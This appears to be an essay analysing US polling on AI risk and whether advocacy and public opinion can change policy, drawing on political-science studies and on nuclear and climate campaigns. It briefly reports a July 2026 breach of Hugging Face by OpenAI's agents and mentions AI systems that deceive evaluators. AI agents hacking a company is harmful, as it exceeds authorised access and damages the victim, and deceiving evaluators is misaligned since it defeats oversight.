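To credit an event with changing opinion, researchers need answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after it, ideally with nothing else important happening in between. The change also has to be large enough to measure. With two polls of 1,000 people each and a share near 50 per cent, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. The effects of advocacy are especially hard to detect this way because even a very popular video barely moves the national average, so a campaign could do some good for years without a detectable change in the polls.

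National concern about AI made its only large jump between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread during that period, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety published their statements, so the timing fits either explanation. Seeing what chatbots could do could make people uneasy without an open letter, but the letters gave journalists a reason to mention extinction in their stories about chatbots.

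Later events make advocacy look less important for general concern. Campaigners did much more in 2025 than in 2023, with a bestselling book and the superintelligence statement, but Pew's national figure in June 2026 was the same as three years before. Without the campaigns, it might have fallen as people got used to the technology. The Observatory's awareness figure, which is closer to what campaigners were trying to change, did rise over those years, from 15 to 24 per cent. They were telling people that AI could cause extinction, not that they should dislike its use in daily life.

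#### Party politics and jobs

Party loyalty explains some of the pattern since 2024. Between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, Trump returned to the White House and backed rapid AI development, and concern about AI rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 5 among Republicans. Americans' views of the economy often shift in a similar way when the presidency changes parties. The share of Republicans who told Pew the economy was excellent or good rose from 10 per cent in September 2024 to 44 per cent a year later. Opinions about AI moved much less, but in the direction one would expect if some people take their cue from the president.

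Fears about job losses have grown. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77 per cent of voters were concerned that AI will take jobs, up 9 points from June 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026.

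General concern about AI stayed level while fears of job losses grew, so those fears can't have raised it much across the whole country. They may have raised it among Democrats, whose expectation of job losses rose by 17 points between 2024 and 2026 while their general concern rose by 10. Republicans' expectation of job losses barely changed. But Democrats may have become gloomier about everything to do with AI because they associate it with Trump and rich technology executives, which would have raised their job fears as well as their general concern. Pew's figures can't show which explanation is right, because both answers changed over the same two years.

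#### Data centres

Opposition to data centres seems to have grown quickly, though no pollster has tracked it with a consistent question. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36 per cent of voters favoured a data centre in their own community, 32 per cent opposed one and 32 per cent were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about the building boom. Five months later, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Some of that difference must come from the wording, perhaps because fewer people could answer "unsure" or because Gallup asked about an "AI" data centre, but I would not expect wording alone to double opposition.

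Concern about AI's effect on the environment also rose, mainly among Democrats. About two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it in September 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned.

Data centres may make AI an important political issue even if it does not rise on the list of national problems. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2026, 61 per cent of registered voters said they dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8 per cent said they like such leaders. Even Republican voters disliked them by about three to one. Candidates can respond to this opposition more easily than to a vague sense that AI is risky. But people who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill may have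 no opinion about extinction, so their opposition does not show whether the warnings reached them.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Polls show little sign that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 changed national opinion. Quinnipiac asked about AI's harm in daily life in March and again in September, and got almost the same result. That question is a poor test, because a person could be horrified that AI agents hacked a company and still expect AI to help with her own work.

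Support for regulation was also already high. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77 per cent of voters told Fox it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. An event two months later can't have created that opinion, though it may have strengthened it.

A simpler reason to expect a small effect is that most people may not have heard the story. It horrified many people in Engagious's August focus groups, but most of them had not heard it before. If they were typical, its effect on the country depended on whether advocates and journalists kept telling it.

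#### The September warnings

The warnings from inside AI companies in September reached far more people than campaign videos did. A researcher publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September said they had followed the news of these calls. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that figure would be a much larger audience than any campaign video had.

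In the Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, about half of respondents also thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26 per cent took the warnings for marketing. This seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding that 74 per cent have little or no trust in those leaders. Perhaps people distrust executives' promises more than their admissions of risk, because admitting risk seems to go against their interests.

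The before-and-after evidence is weak, however. The share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in Reuters/Ipsos's August poll to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the series began in March. With 1,277 respondents in September and a margin of error of 3 points, the increase may well be noise. The August poll was also taken after the breach, so the comparison can only reflect what followed it.

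Several other September polls found widespread concern but have no earlier wave for comparison. In late September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These gaps could mean that the warnings mainly persuaded Democrats while Trump was dismissing them, or that the parties had already diverged by June, as Pew's series shows.

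A better test is possible because the Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to collect a good baseline. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the center asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack. A third survey with the same questions would show how much opinion moved after that discovery, compared with how much it moved in the spring. It still couldn't separate the effect of the breach from the effect of everything that happened in September, unless Annenberg also asked people which of these events they had heard of.

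## How public opinion affects government decisions

Most American voters call federal action on AI regulation urgent, but even large majorities often fail to get the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Within four years, the government had adopted about 43 per cent of the changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured, and about 30 per cent of those that only a narrow majority favoured.

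These figures fit two accounts. In the first, public opinion influences the government, but American institutions make any change so difficult that even strong public pressure usually fails. In the second, the government follows wealthy people and organised interests, and the public gets its way when it agrees with them. Raising public concern about AI is a promising strategy only if the first account is at least partly true.

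### Whether policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American public opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979, since a match at one moment could be a coincidence. The two moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance, so the connection is real but modest. It was strongest for large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues. The rise in Americans' concern about AI in 2023 was large and has lasted, but AI is not yet a salient issue.

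In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of how public opinion affects policy. Public opinion had some effect in about three quarters of the relationships the studies examined, and a clearly important effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public, and it remained strong when researchers took interest groups and elites into account.

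One problem is that such studies usually start from survey questions, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects that already have the public's attention. *Democracy's Denominator* reports an analysis that started instead from hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000. It found little or no relationship between opinion and policy, and a negative one on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. The negative relationship challenges the idea that attention will make governments listen. However, issues may stay in the news because the government is not doing what people want, in which case the attention did not cause the mismatch.

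Evidence from the American states is more encouraging. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) used eight decades of data to measure how liberal each state's public and policies were. When a state's public moved left or right, its policies later tended to follow, especially on social issues. According to MIT News, this response was stronger outside the South. Only a fraction of the policy change came from one party replacing another in office. Much of it apparently came from sitting politicians changing their positions, so an awareness campaign may be able to affect policy without unseating anyone. But policy responded slowly, and large shifts built up from small ones over many years.

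A government can respond to public opinion and still often go against the majority. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) examined 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Suppose, for example, that support for an AI testing law ranges from 55 to 75 per cent across ten states, and only the five with the most support pass it. Support then predicts which states pass the law, but majorities in the other five don't get what they want. In such a case, raising support from 60 to 70 per cent might matter more than raising it from 45 to 55, although only the second change creates a majority.

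Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion somewhat more often than policy does. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66 per cent of the time. A bill can still fail when most legislators support it, because a committee may never release it or a governor may veto it.

### Why demand falls after a law passes

Public demand for a policy tends to fall once the government supplies it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, developed this idea for government spending. Let P* be the amount of a policy that people want, P the amount they have, and R how much more they say they want when a pollster asks. Then

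R = P* − P

and a responsive government raises P when R is positive. A thermostat works in the same way, switching the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public wants AI rules with a strictness (P*) of 60 out of 100 and current rules are at 20, so the gap (R) is 40. A year of warnings raises P* to 70 and R to 50. Congress then passes a law that raises strictness to 45, and R falls to 25. A pollster who asks whether the government should do more will find that demand has halved, although people want stricter rules than they did before the warnings. Opponents could cite the poll as proof that the panic is over. Campaigners would have trouble getting a second law, even though the first closed only half the gap.

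Voters rarely read laws, so they must learn about current policy in other ways. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka explain that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way national policy is heading. If people react to coverage, a weak AI law with a well-publicised signing ceremony could lower public demand for more regulation almost as much as a strong one. If an agency later weakened the rules and no one reported it, that demand would not recover.

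The thermostatic model doesn't fit every issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner) sorts issues into partisan ones, nonpartisan ones and ones that reflect a cultural shift. It applies the model to partisan issues, whereas cultural shifts produce long trends in one direction. AI doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups. Soroka and Wlezien find that the public as a whole responds to policy, but in Pew's surveys, concern about AI has risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans since 2024. That looks more like people following their party than the public responding to policy, though it isn't a direct test, because Pew asked about concern rather than demand for regulation.

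### Whether average citizens have any influence of their own

Gilens and Page tried to separate the public's influence on policy from the influence of people who share its views. Gilens and his assistants had collected 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. He used the richer group to represent economic elites.

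To measure organised interests, he recorded the position of each group on a list of powerful lobbies and industries, and calculated

ln(S₊ + ½W₊ + 1) − ln(S₋ + ½W₋ + 1)

where S₊ and W₊ are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and S₋ and W₋ the numbers strongly and somewhat against. The logarithms mean that an eleventh group on one side adds less than a second one does. If five groups strongly oppose a change and none supports it, the score is −ln 6, or about −1.8.

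Each of the three influences that Gilens and Page studied predicted, on its own, whether the government adopted a change. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76 and from 0.59 to 0.56. The table shows the model's predictions when support in one group changes and the others are neutral.

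| Group | Low support | Chance of adoption | High support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | A small minority | About 30% | A large majority | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | One in five | 18% | Four in five | 45% |
| Interest groups | Five strongly opposed | 16% | Strongly favourable overall | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Newspapers reported this as a finding that America is an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

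Critics replied that average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for measurement error. When two predictors are so alike, their separate effects can be estimated only from the few cases where they differ, and chance can determine which one appears to matter. Bashir (2015) tested this by generating artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method still estimated it as practically zero. He calculated that a true coefficient of 0.41 was about 40 per cent as likely as one of 0.03 to produce the published result, which therefore favours "no influence" over "substantial influence" by only about 2.5 to 1.

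Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the middle class and the rich were on the same side of 89.6 per cent of the policies. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, adds that even where the two groups' support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had ignored the rich and represented the middle class. The policies that the middle class liked most were typically popular among the rich too.

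But these counts don't show that average citizens caused any of their victories. In 107 of the 185 disagreements, the middle opposed a change that the rich wanted. Since most proposed changes fail anyway, the middle would have won most of those cases even if politicians had ignored it. The 78 cases where the middle wanted a change and the rich did not are a better test of its influence. The government adopted 26 per cent of those changes. According to Bashir, it adopted 23 per cent of the changes that neither group wanted. So support from the middle alone seems to have added almost nothing to a change's chance of adoption, although 78 cases are too few to rule out an effect of ten percentage points. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the rich wanted.

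The data also end in 2002, before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 made it easier for wealthy people to finance campaigns. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) report that the share of electoral giving from the top 1 per cent of donors then grew 2.7 times. They also report that legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy and less responsive to poorer people, most clearly on taxes, spending and other bills where the two groups disagreed.

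For AI, the result about interest groups probably matters more than the dispute about income. Nobody has shown that affluent people want less AI regulation than everybody else, but some companies plainly do. In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of business groups had a slight negative correlation with what average citizens wanted. Business groups had almost twice the combined influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on each issue. A typical business group was about as influential as a typical membership group. If that holds for AI, people concerned about its risks will have more influence on policy if they join organisations than if they only answer polls.

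### Why it matters who is watching

A politician who ignores public opinion on AI takes a risk only if some voters will punish her for it. In Puck's July 2026 survey, 2 per cent of voters called AI the country's biggest issue. If all of them had backed the same senator and then switched to her opponent because of one vote on AI, her lead would shrink by 4 percentage points, since each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to her opponent. Many senators win by much more than that, and in reality the 2 per cent would be divided between the parties. If 10 per cent of voters put AI first, the same switch would cut her lead by 20 points, and few seats would be safe.

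Politicians also consider how voters might react later. A member of Congress may expect voters to blame whoever blocked an AI safety bill if a disaster happens, and so vote for the bill even while AI is a low priority for voters. The political scientist V. O. Key called these potential reactions latent opinion. Latent opinion gives the public some influence over issues it is not following, but Gilens and Page found no evidence that politicians' fear of groups that might organise later brings policy closer to what average citizens want.

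In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way on issues that few people follow, but loses ground when the public is paying close attention. He mainly studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan developed their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers cared a great deal about these rules, but voters hardly cared at all, so politicians gained nothing by mastering the details and deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers lobbied, sat on the working groups that drafted the rules and influenced press coverage, and they mostly got what they wanted.

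Culpepper contrasts takeover rules with executive pay, which was easy to understand and made voters angry. Once pay was in the headlines, politicians had a reason to learn about it and to oppose managers, whose expertise and contacts then counted for less. But Culpepper didn't control which subjects became salient, and these two also differ in other ways. Takeover rules are harder to explain than a bonus, and a government that gets them wrong may do more damage to the economy.

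Mark Smith studied four decades of issues, 2,364 in all, on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took a stand and most businesses agreed. Issues that unite business tend to be prominent, and Smith argued that business's success on them rose and fell with public opinion and elections. According to Gilens and Page, Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues examined 98 cases in Congress and found that the side with greater resources had only a modest tendency to win.

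Public attention rarely lasts until the details of a law are settled. A legislature can pass an AI law while the subject is prominent in the news, and leave an agency or a standards committee to decide two years later what counts as an adequate test. By then, most of the people still involved will be paid by companies to take part. Culpepper's theory implies that a campaign can get a law passed and still lose when the detailed rules are written, unless it keeps some experts working on the subject after the public has moved on.

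### Experiments with news coverage and legislators

The studies described so far are observational comparisons of opinion and policy, but several researchers have run experiments.

Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to cover subjects at randomly chosen times. In each of 35 experiments, described in *Science* in 2017, a few of the outlets published stories on a broad policy area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the stories. Over the week of publication, Americans wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about the policy area than they otherwise would have. That equals 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume, or about 9 per cent more posts per day. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by about 2 points towards the articles' position.

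This is strong evidence that even a few small outlets can increase public discussion of a subject if they publish together. It doesn't show that any politician noticed, and a week-long rise in discussion is unlikely to change which issues people rank first. The effect may also be smaller for a subject already in the news every day, as AI was by autumn 2026.

Legislators may go against public opinion because they don't know what it is. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposal for using the state's budget surplus. Shortly before the vote, they sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 state House members the results for their own districts. These members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted, and the effect was concentrated in districts where the proposal was less popular than elsewhere.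 With only 35 members in each group, a simple comparison would need a gap of about 23 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

A much larger attempt to inform legislators failed. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to view their constituents' opinions online. Only 11 per cent did, and they were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought. New Mexico's legislators got one figure about one bill just before they voted on it, which is probably much harder to ignore than a website full of polls. On this evidence, a national survey that finds concern about AI will do little by itself, but a campaigner who shows a senator a survey of her own state about a pending bill might change her vote.

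Daniel Bergan tested whether messages from the public change how legislators vote. In 2006, when the New Hampshire House was considering a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars, groups in favour of the ban had supporters email some legislators, whom Bergan had chosen at random. The emails raised support for the ban by about 20 percentage points in a key vote. In a later experiment in Michigan, he and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points.

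New Hampshire is an unusually favourable place for such a campaign. Its House has 400 members, who each represent about 3,300 people, earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. A legislator there is likely to read her own email and may know the person who sent it, whereas a member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and staff who sort and count the messages. Smoking bans and anti-bullying laws also had no opponent with as much at stake as an AI company has in rules on frontier models. Effects of 12 or 20 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a vote in Congress on AI.

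### Protests

Large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so a district that has a big march and then votes for the marchers' candidates might have done so anyway. To get around this problem, Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used the weather on 15 April 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. They compared places where it rained that day with places that were equally likely to have rain but stayed dry. Fewer people turned out where it rained, but the two groups of places should have been politically similar otherwise.

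The movement later had more local organisers and raised more money where the weather was good. Republicans also did better there in the November 2010 congressional elections. Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 more Republican votes. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies began to vote more conservatively. Rallies can apparently create support as well as display it, perhaps because people who met at these rallies went on to recruit others.

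Jonathan Mellon has criticised studies of this kind by listing 194 variables that earlier research had linked to the weather. The comparison fails if rain affects the outcome in some other way. That seems a minor worry here, because it is hard to see how else one wet day in April could change an election 19 months later. A more serious weakness is that rain falls over whole regions, so hundreds of counties may have shared a few weather systems. The study would then have fewer independent comparisons than counties.

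The Tea Party also had advantages that campaigners on AI lack. Several hundred thousand people attended its rallies, a television network promoted them, and one of the two main parties was ready to adopt the cause. At 14 votes per protester, a rally of 100 people at the Capitol would yield 1,400 votes, but they would be spread across the protesters' home states and no party would gain them.

Protesters' tactics also affect the result. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Nonviolent protests also led to more discussion of civil rights in newspapers and Congress, particularly when the police or hostile crowds attacked the protesters. When protesters themselves used violence, the discussion shifted towards crime and public order. Wasow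 used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to decide that year's election.

The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. The finding on nonviolent protest does not rely on chance differences in the weather, so other causes are harder to rule out. The numbers are also hard to apply to AI, because television viewers could see the injustice when police attacked peaceful marchers, while footage of a march against superintelligence would show little of the danger itself.

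### How far these findings apply to AI

None of these studies concerned AI, and AI differs from most of the issues they covered in ways that mostly make public influence harder.

AI risk is a technical subject, whereas Gilens collected questions that people could answer with "favour" or "oppose", and much of the research on the thermostatic model asks whether the government should spend more or less. A majority can want companies to test AI systems without having any view on which test would catch a system that deceives its evaluators. Public opinion is therefore more likely to determine whether a law passes than what is in it, and Culpepper's account of corporate takeovers suggests that companies will have the most influence over the law's contents. This is less of a problem for demands that anyone can check, such as a ban on a certain kind of system or a veto over a local data centre.

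A complicated subject may also give politicians more room to shape public opinion. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi, in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, argue that popularity should help a president pass legislation most when an issue is both salient and complex, so that people care about it but don't know enough to have firm views. If AI becomes such an issue, a popular president could get a safety law through Congress more easily than a law on a familiar issue like abortion, or could just as easily persuade people that no safety law is necessary.

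Olson's theory predicts that the few large companies leading AI development will organise easily against a rule that hurts them all. But their small number also makes it easier for journalists to name them and the people who run them, so the industry will find it harder to avoid public attention than the thousands of managers in Culpepper's cases did. The companies also disagree about regulation. When one asks for it and another opposes it, legislators hear expert advice on both sides and have less reason to defer to the industry.

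Opponents of AI regulation can argue that domestic rules will hand the lead to China, an argument restaurants could not use against smoking bans. This argument need not be decisive, since American states compete with each other for employers, and Caughey and Warshaw still found that state policy follows opinion. But a state that loses a factory can see the loss and change course, whereas a government that slows its own developers may never know whether it made a foreign catastrophe more or less likely. The public may also have less say over a treaty than over a domestic law, which is a particular problem for campaigners who want an international ban on superintelligence. Gilens and Page cite earlier work indicating that ordinary Americans have little or no influence on foreign policy once the influence of business leaders and other elites is taken into account.

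Time may be the hardest condition to meet. The slow adjustment that Caughey and Warshaw found in the states is little help if dangerous systems are only a few years away. Federal policy does not respond much faster. An 80 per cent majority has a 43 per cent chance of getting its way within four years. If the chance is the same each year, it is about 13 per cent in the first year. Gilens and Page note that most of the changes came within two years, but even if all of them did, the first-year chance would be only about 25 per cent. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, when salience rises within days and a bill that was hopeless a month earlier may pass with little debate. Legislators are then likely to use whatever draft they already have, so campaigners who expect an emergency need to have the text ready beforehand.

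## What happened with nuclear weapons, nuclear power and climate change

Nuclear war, reactor accidents and global warming each frightened large numbers of people long before AI did, and governments responded very differently to each. Fear of nuclear war probably brought the United States into arms talks sooner than its president had planned. Climate change has worried people for decades, but policy has moved slowly. Fear of reactor accidents helped stop reactor construction in many democracies, and many people now argue that this caused deaths because those countries burned coal and gas instead. Historians still disagree about how much difference the fear made in each case, because they can't observe what would have happened without it.

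### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her proposal, a halt by both countries to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, became the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Its organisers wanted to appeal to the mainstream, so they turned down East Coast peace groups' offers to host the campaign, set up in St Louis, and took their resolution to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

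The nuclear freeze campaign became far larger than any on AI so far. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, and more than 2.3 million signed petitions. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot. Together with local votes, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against.

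The government never adopted the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. President Ronald Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, although the FBI had no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered frightened voters a different remedy. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin. News coverage had already dropped, and the campaign dwindled.

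Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded anyway, because Reagan changed course while it was at its height. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, shortly after two senators proposed a freeze resolution, he began to say in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later told Wittner that the administration had feared the movement could cost it votes in Congress and perhaps the 1984 election. McFarlane's account is good evidence that the administration felt threatened, but weaker evidence that the movement changed policy, because the administration first responded by sending officials around the country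 to attack the freeze.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes the narrower claim, in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), that pressure from the movement led the Reagan administration to begin arms talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and to work faster on its own proposals. Reagan had wanted to finish modernising the American arsenal first. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details. Knopf's statistical analysis in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Knopf had worked for the movement as a student, so he had some reason to hope that it had mattered, but he concluded that it failed to get its own proposal adopted.

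Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* reports the common view that the activists had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. The timing partly supports this view. The large agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the freeze campaign was already fading. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles also resembled an offer that Reagan had made in 1981 and the Soviets had refused, so the treaty became possible mostly because the Soviet position changed.

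But Western activists may have influenced Gorbachev too. He said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations, and he met their leaders often. A politician risks little by complimenting peace groups, so Evangelista's research in Russian archives is better evidence than Gorbachev's account. If Evangelista is right, much of the activists' influence came from experts who persuaded one unusually receptive leader, and American voters had little to do with that part. Reagan may also have needed less persuading than his early policies suggested. The dissertation *Looking over the Horizon* points out that mass movements and both leaders supported abolishing nuclear weapons in the same decade, which makes it hard to tell who was influencing whom.

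Knopf's claim about timing is the easiest to defend, because it requires only that pressure brought forward talks that might have happened later anyway. Earlier talks could still matter a great deal if the danger is high in the meantime.

An earlier movement, which protested in the 1950s against nuclear tests that spread radioactive fallout, got closer to what it asked for. President Eisenhower preferred other arms control proposals, but Knopf finds that protest at home and abroad led his administration to give top priority to halting tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They continued testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after the treaty. The treaty reduced fallout, the harm that had alarmed people most, but the arms race continued.

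### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Crossen, Smith and colleagues' *Before and after the day after* (1986) puts its audience at just over 80 million, and EBSCO's *The Day After* puts it at about 100 million. At least a third of the country saw the same warning on the same evening, and most viewers must have known that their neighbours were watching too. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, Brandon Stoddard, the executive behind the film, felt that fear had paralysed people and wanted them to talk about nuclear war and decide what to do about it. After the film, ABC broadcast a discussion with guests including the astronomer Carl Sagan and Henry Kissinger.

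Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. They found that the film had not transformed opinions about weapons or nuclear war. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not set off a new movement. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan, perhaps because people rally behind a president when they feel threatened.

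Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects. They surveyed the same household respondents two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to respondents, and more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities. They also felt more helpless. They gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it.

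These results are compatible, because a woman can think about nuclear war much more often without changing her mind about missiles, especially if she already wanted a freeze, as 72 per cent did. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Schofield survey as evidence that the film mobilised the public, but the survey recorded only what people intended to do, and Crossen's team found no widespread action. The combination also fits poorly with the theory of fear appeals, which predicts that people who feel unable to help will try to calm themselves instead of planning to act.

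The film may not have caused all of the change. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the effects across their whole sample, including people who hadn't watched, and they credit the film's publicity. But in the same week, the West German parliament accepted new American missiles and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effects of the film from those of that news. Powell also notes in a master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling by late 1983, when the film aired.

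Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) counts the film among the events of that autumn that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The diary supports this less than people who quote only its first line suggest. Mental Floss quotes Reagan as concluding that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure that nuclear war never happened. He could have drawn both conclusions from what he already believed, since he had been saying for 18 months that nobody could win a nuclear war.

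### Climate change

Climate campaigners have had much longer to turn awareness into policy. In a review of American polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that about four in ten Americans had heard or read of the greenhouse effect in 1986, and about nine in ten by 2006. In those years, the United States signed a 1992 climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions and declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which did. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2023.

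One reason is that people worried about the climate but didn't make it a high priority. In January 2009, Pew Research Center asked Americans which of 20 issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Global warming came last, chosen by 30 per cent. That summer the House passed a bill to limit emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Even in 2026, fewer registered voters said climate and environmental policy was very important to their vote than said AI was.

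Low salience is only part of the explanation. Fossil fuel companies also lobbied against limits, and many of the benefits of lower emissions go to other countries. Even so, Britain passed a climate law in 2008 with support from all the main parties, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. Germany began to subsidise solar power generously in 2000, which helped manufacturers cut the price of panels for everybody. A concerned public in one rich country can therefore make a problem easier to solve elsewhere, if its government pays for something that other countries will want to buy.

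*An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about Al Gore's campaign on climate change, is the best-studied attempt to raise concern with a film. It won an Academy Award and became the fourth highest-grossing documentary at the time. Unlike *The Day After*, it could leave viewers more hopeful about their own influence. The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* describes a British study in which people who saw clips felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived.

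Nolan ran two studies, one with moviegoers and one with students, for *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). Seeing the film increased viewers' knowledge and concern about climate change and their willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. But the willingness students expressed right after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

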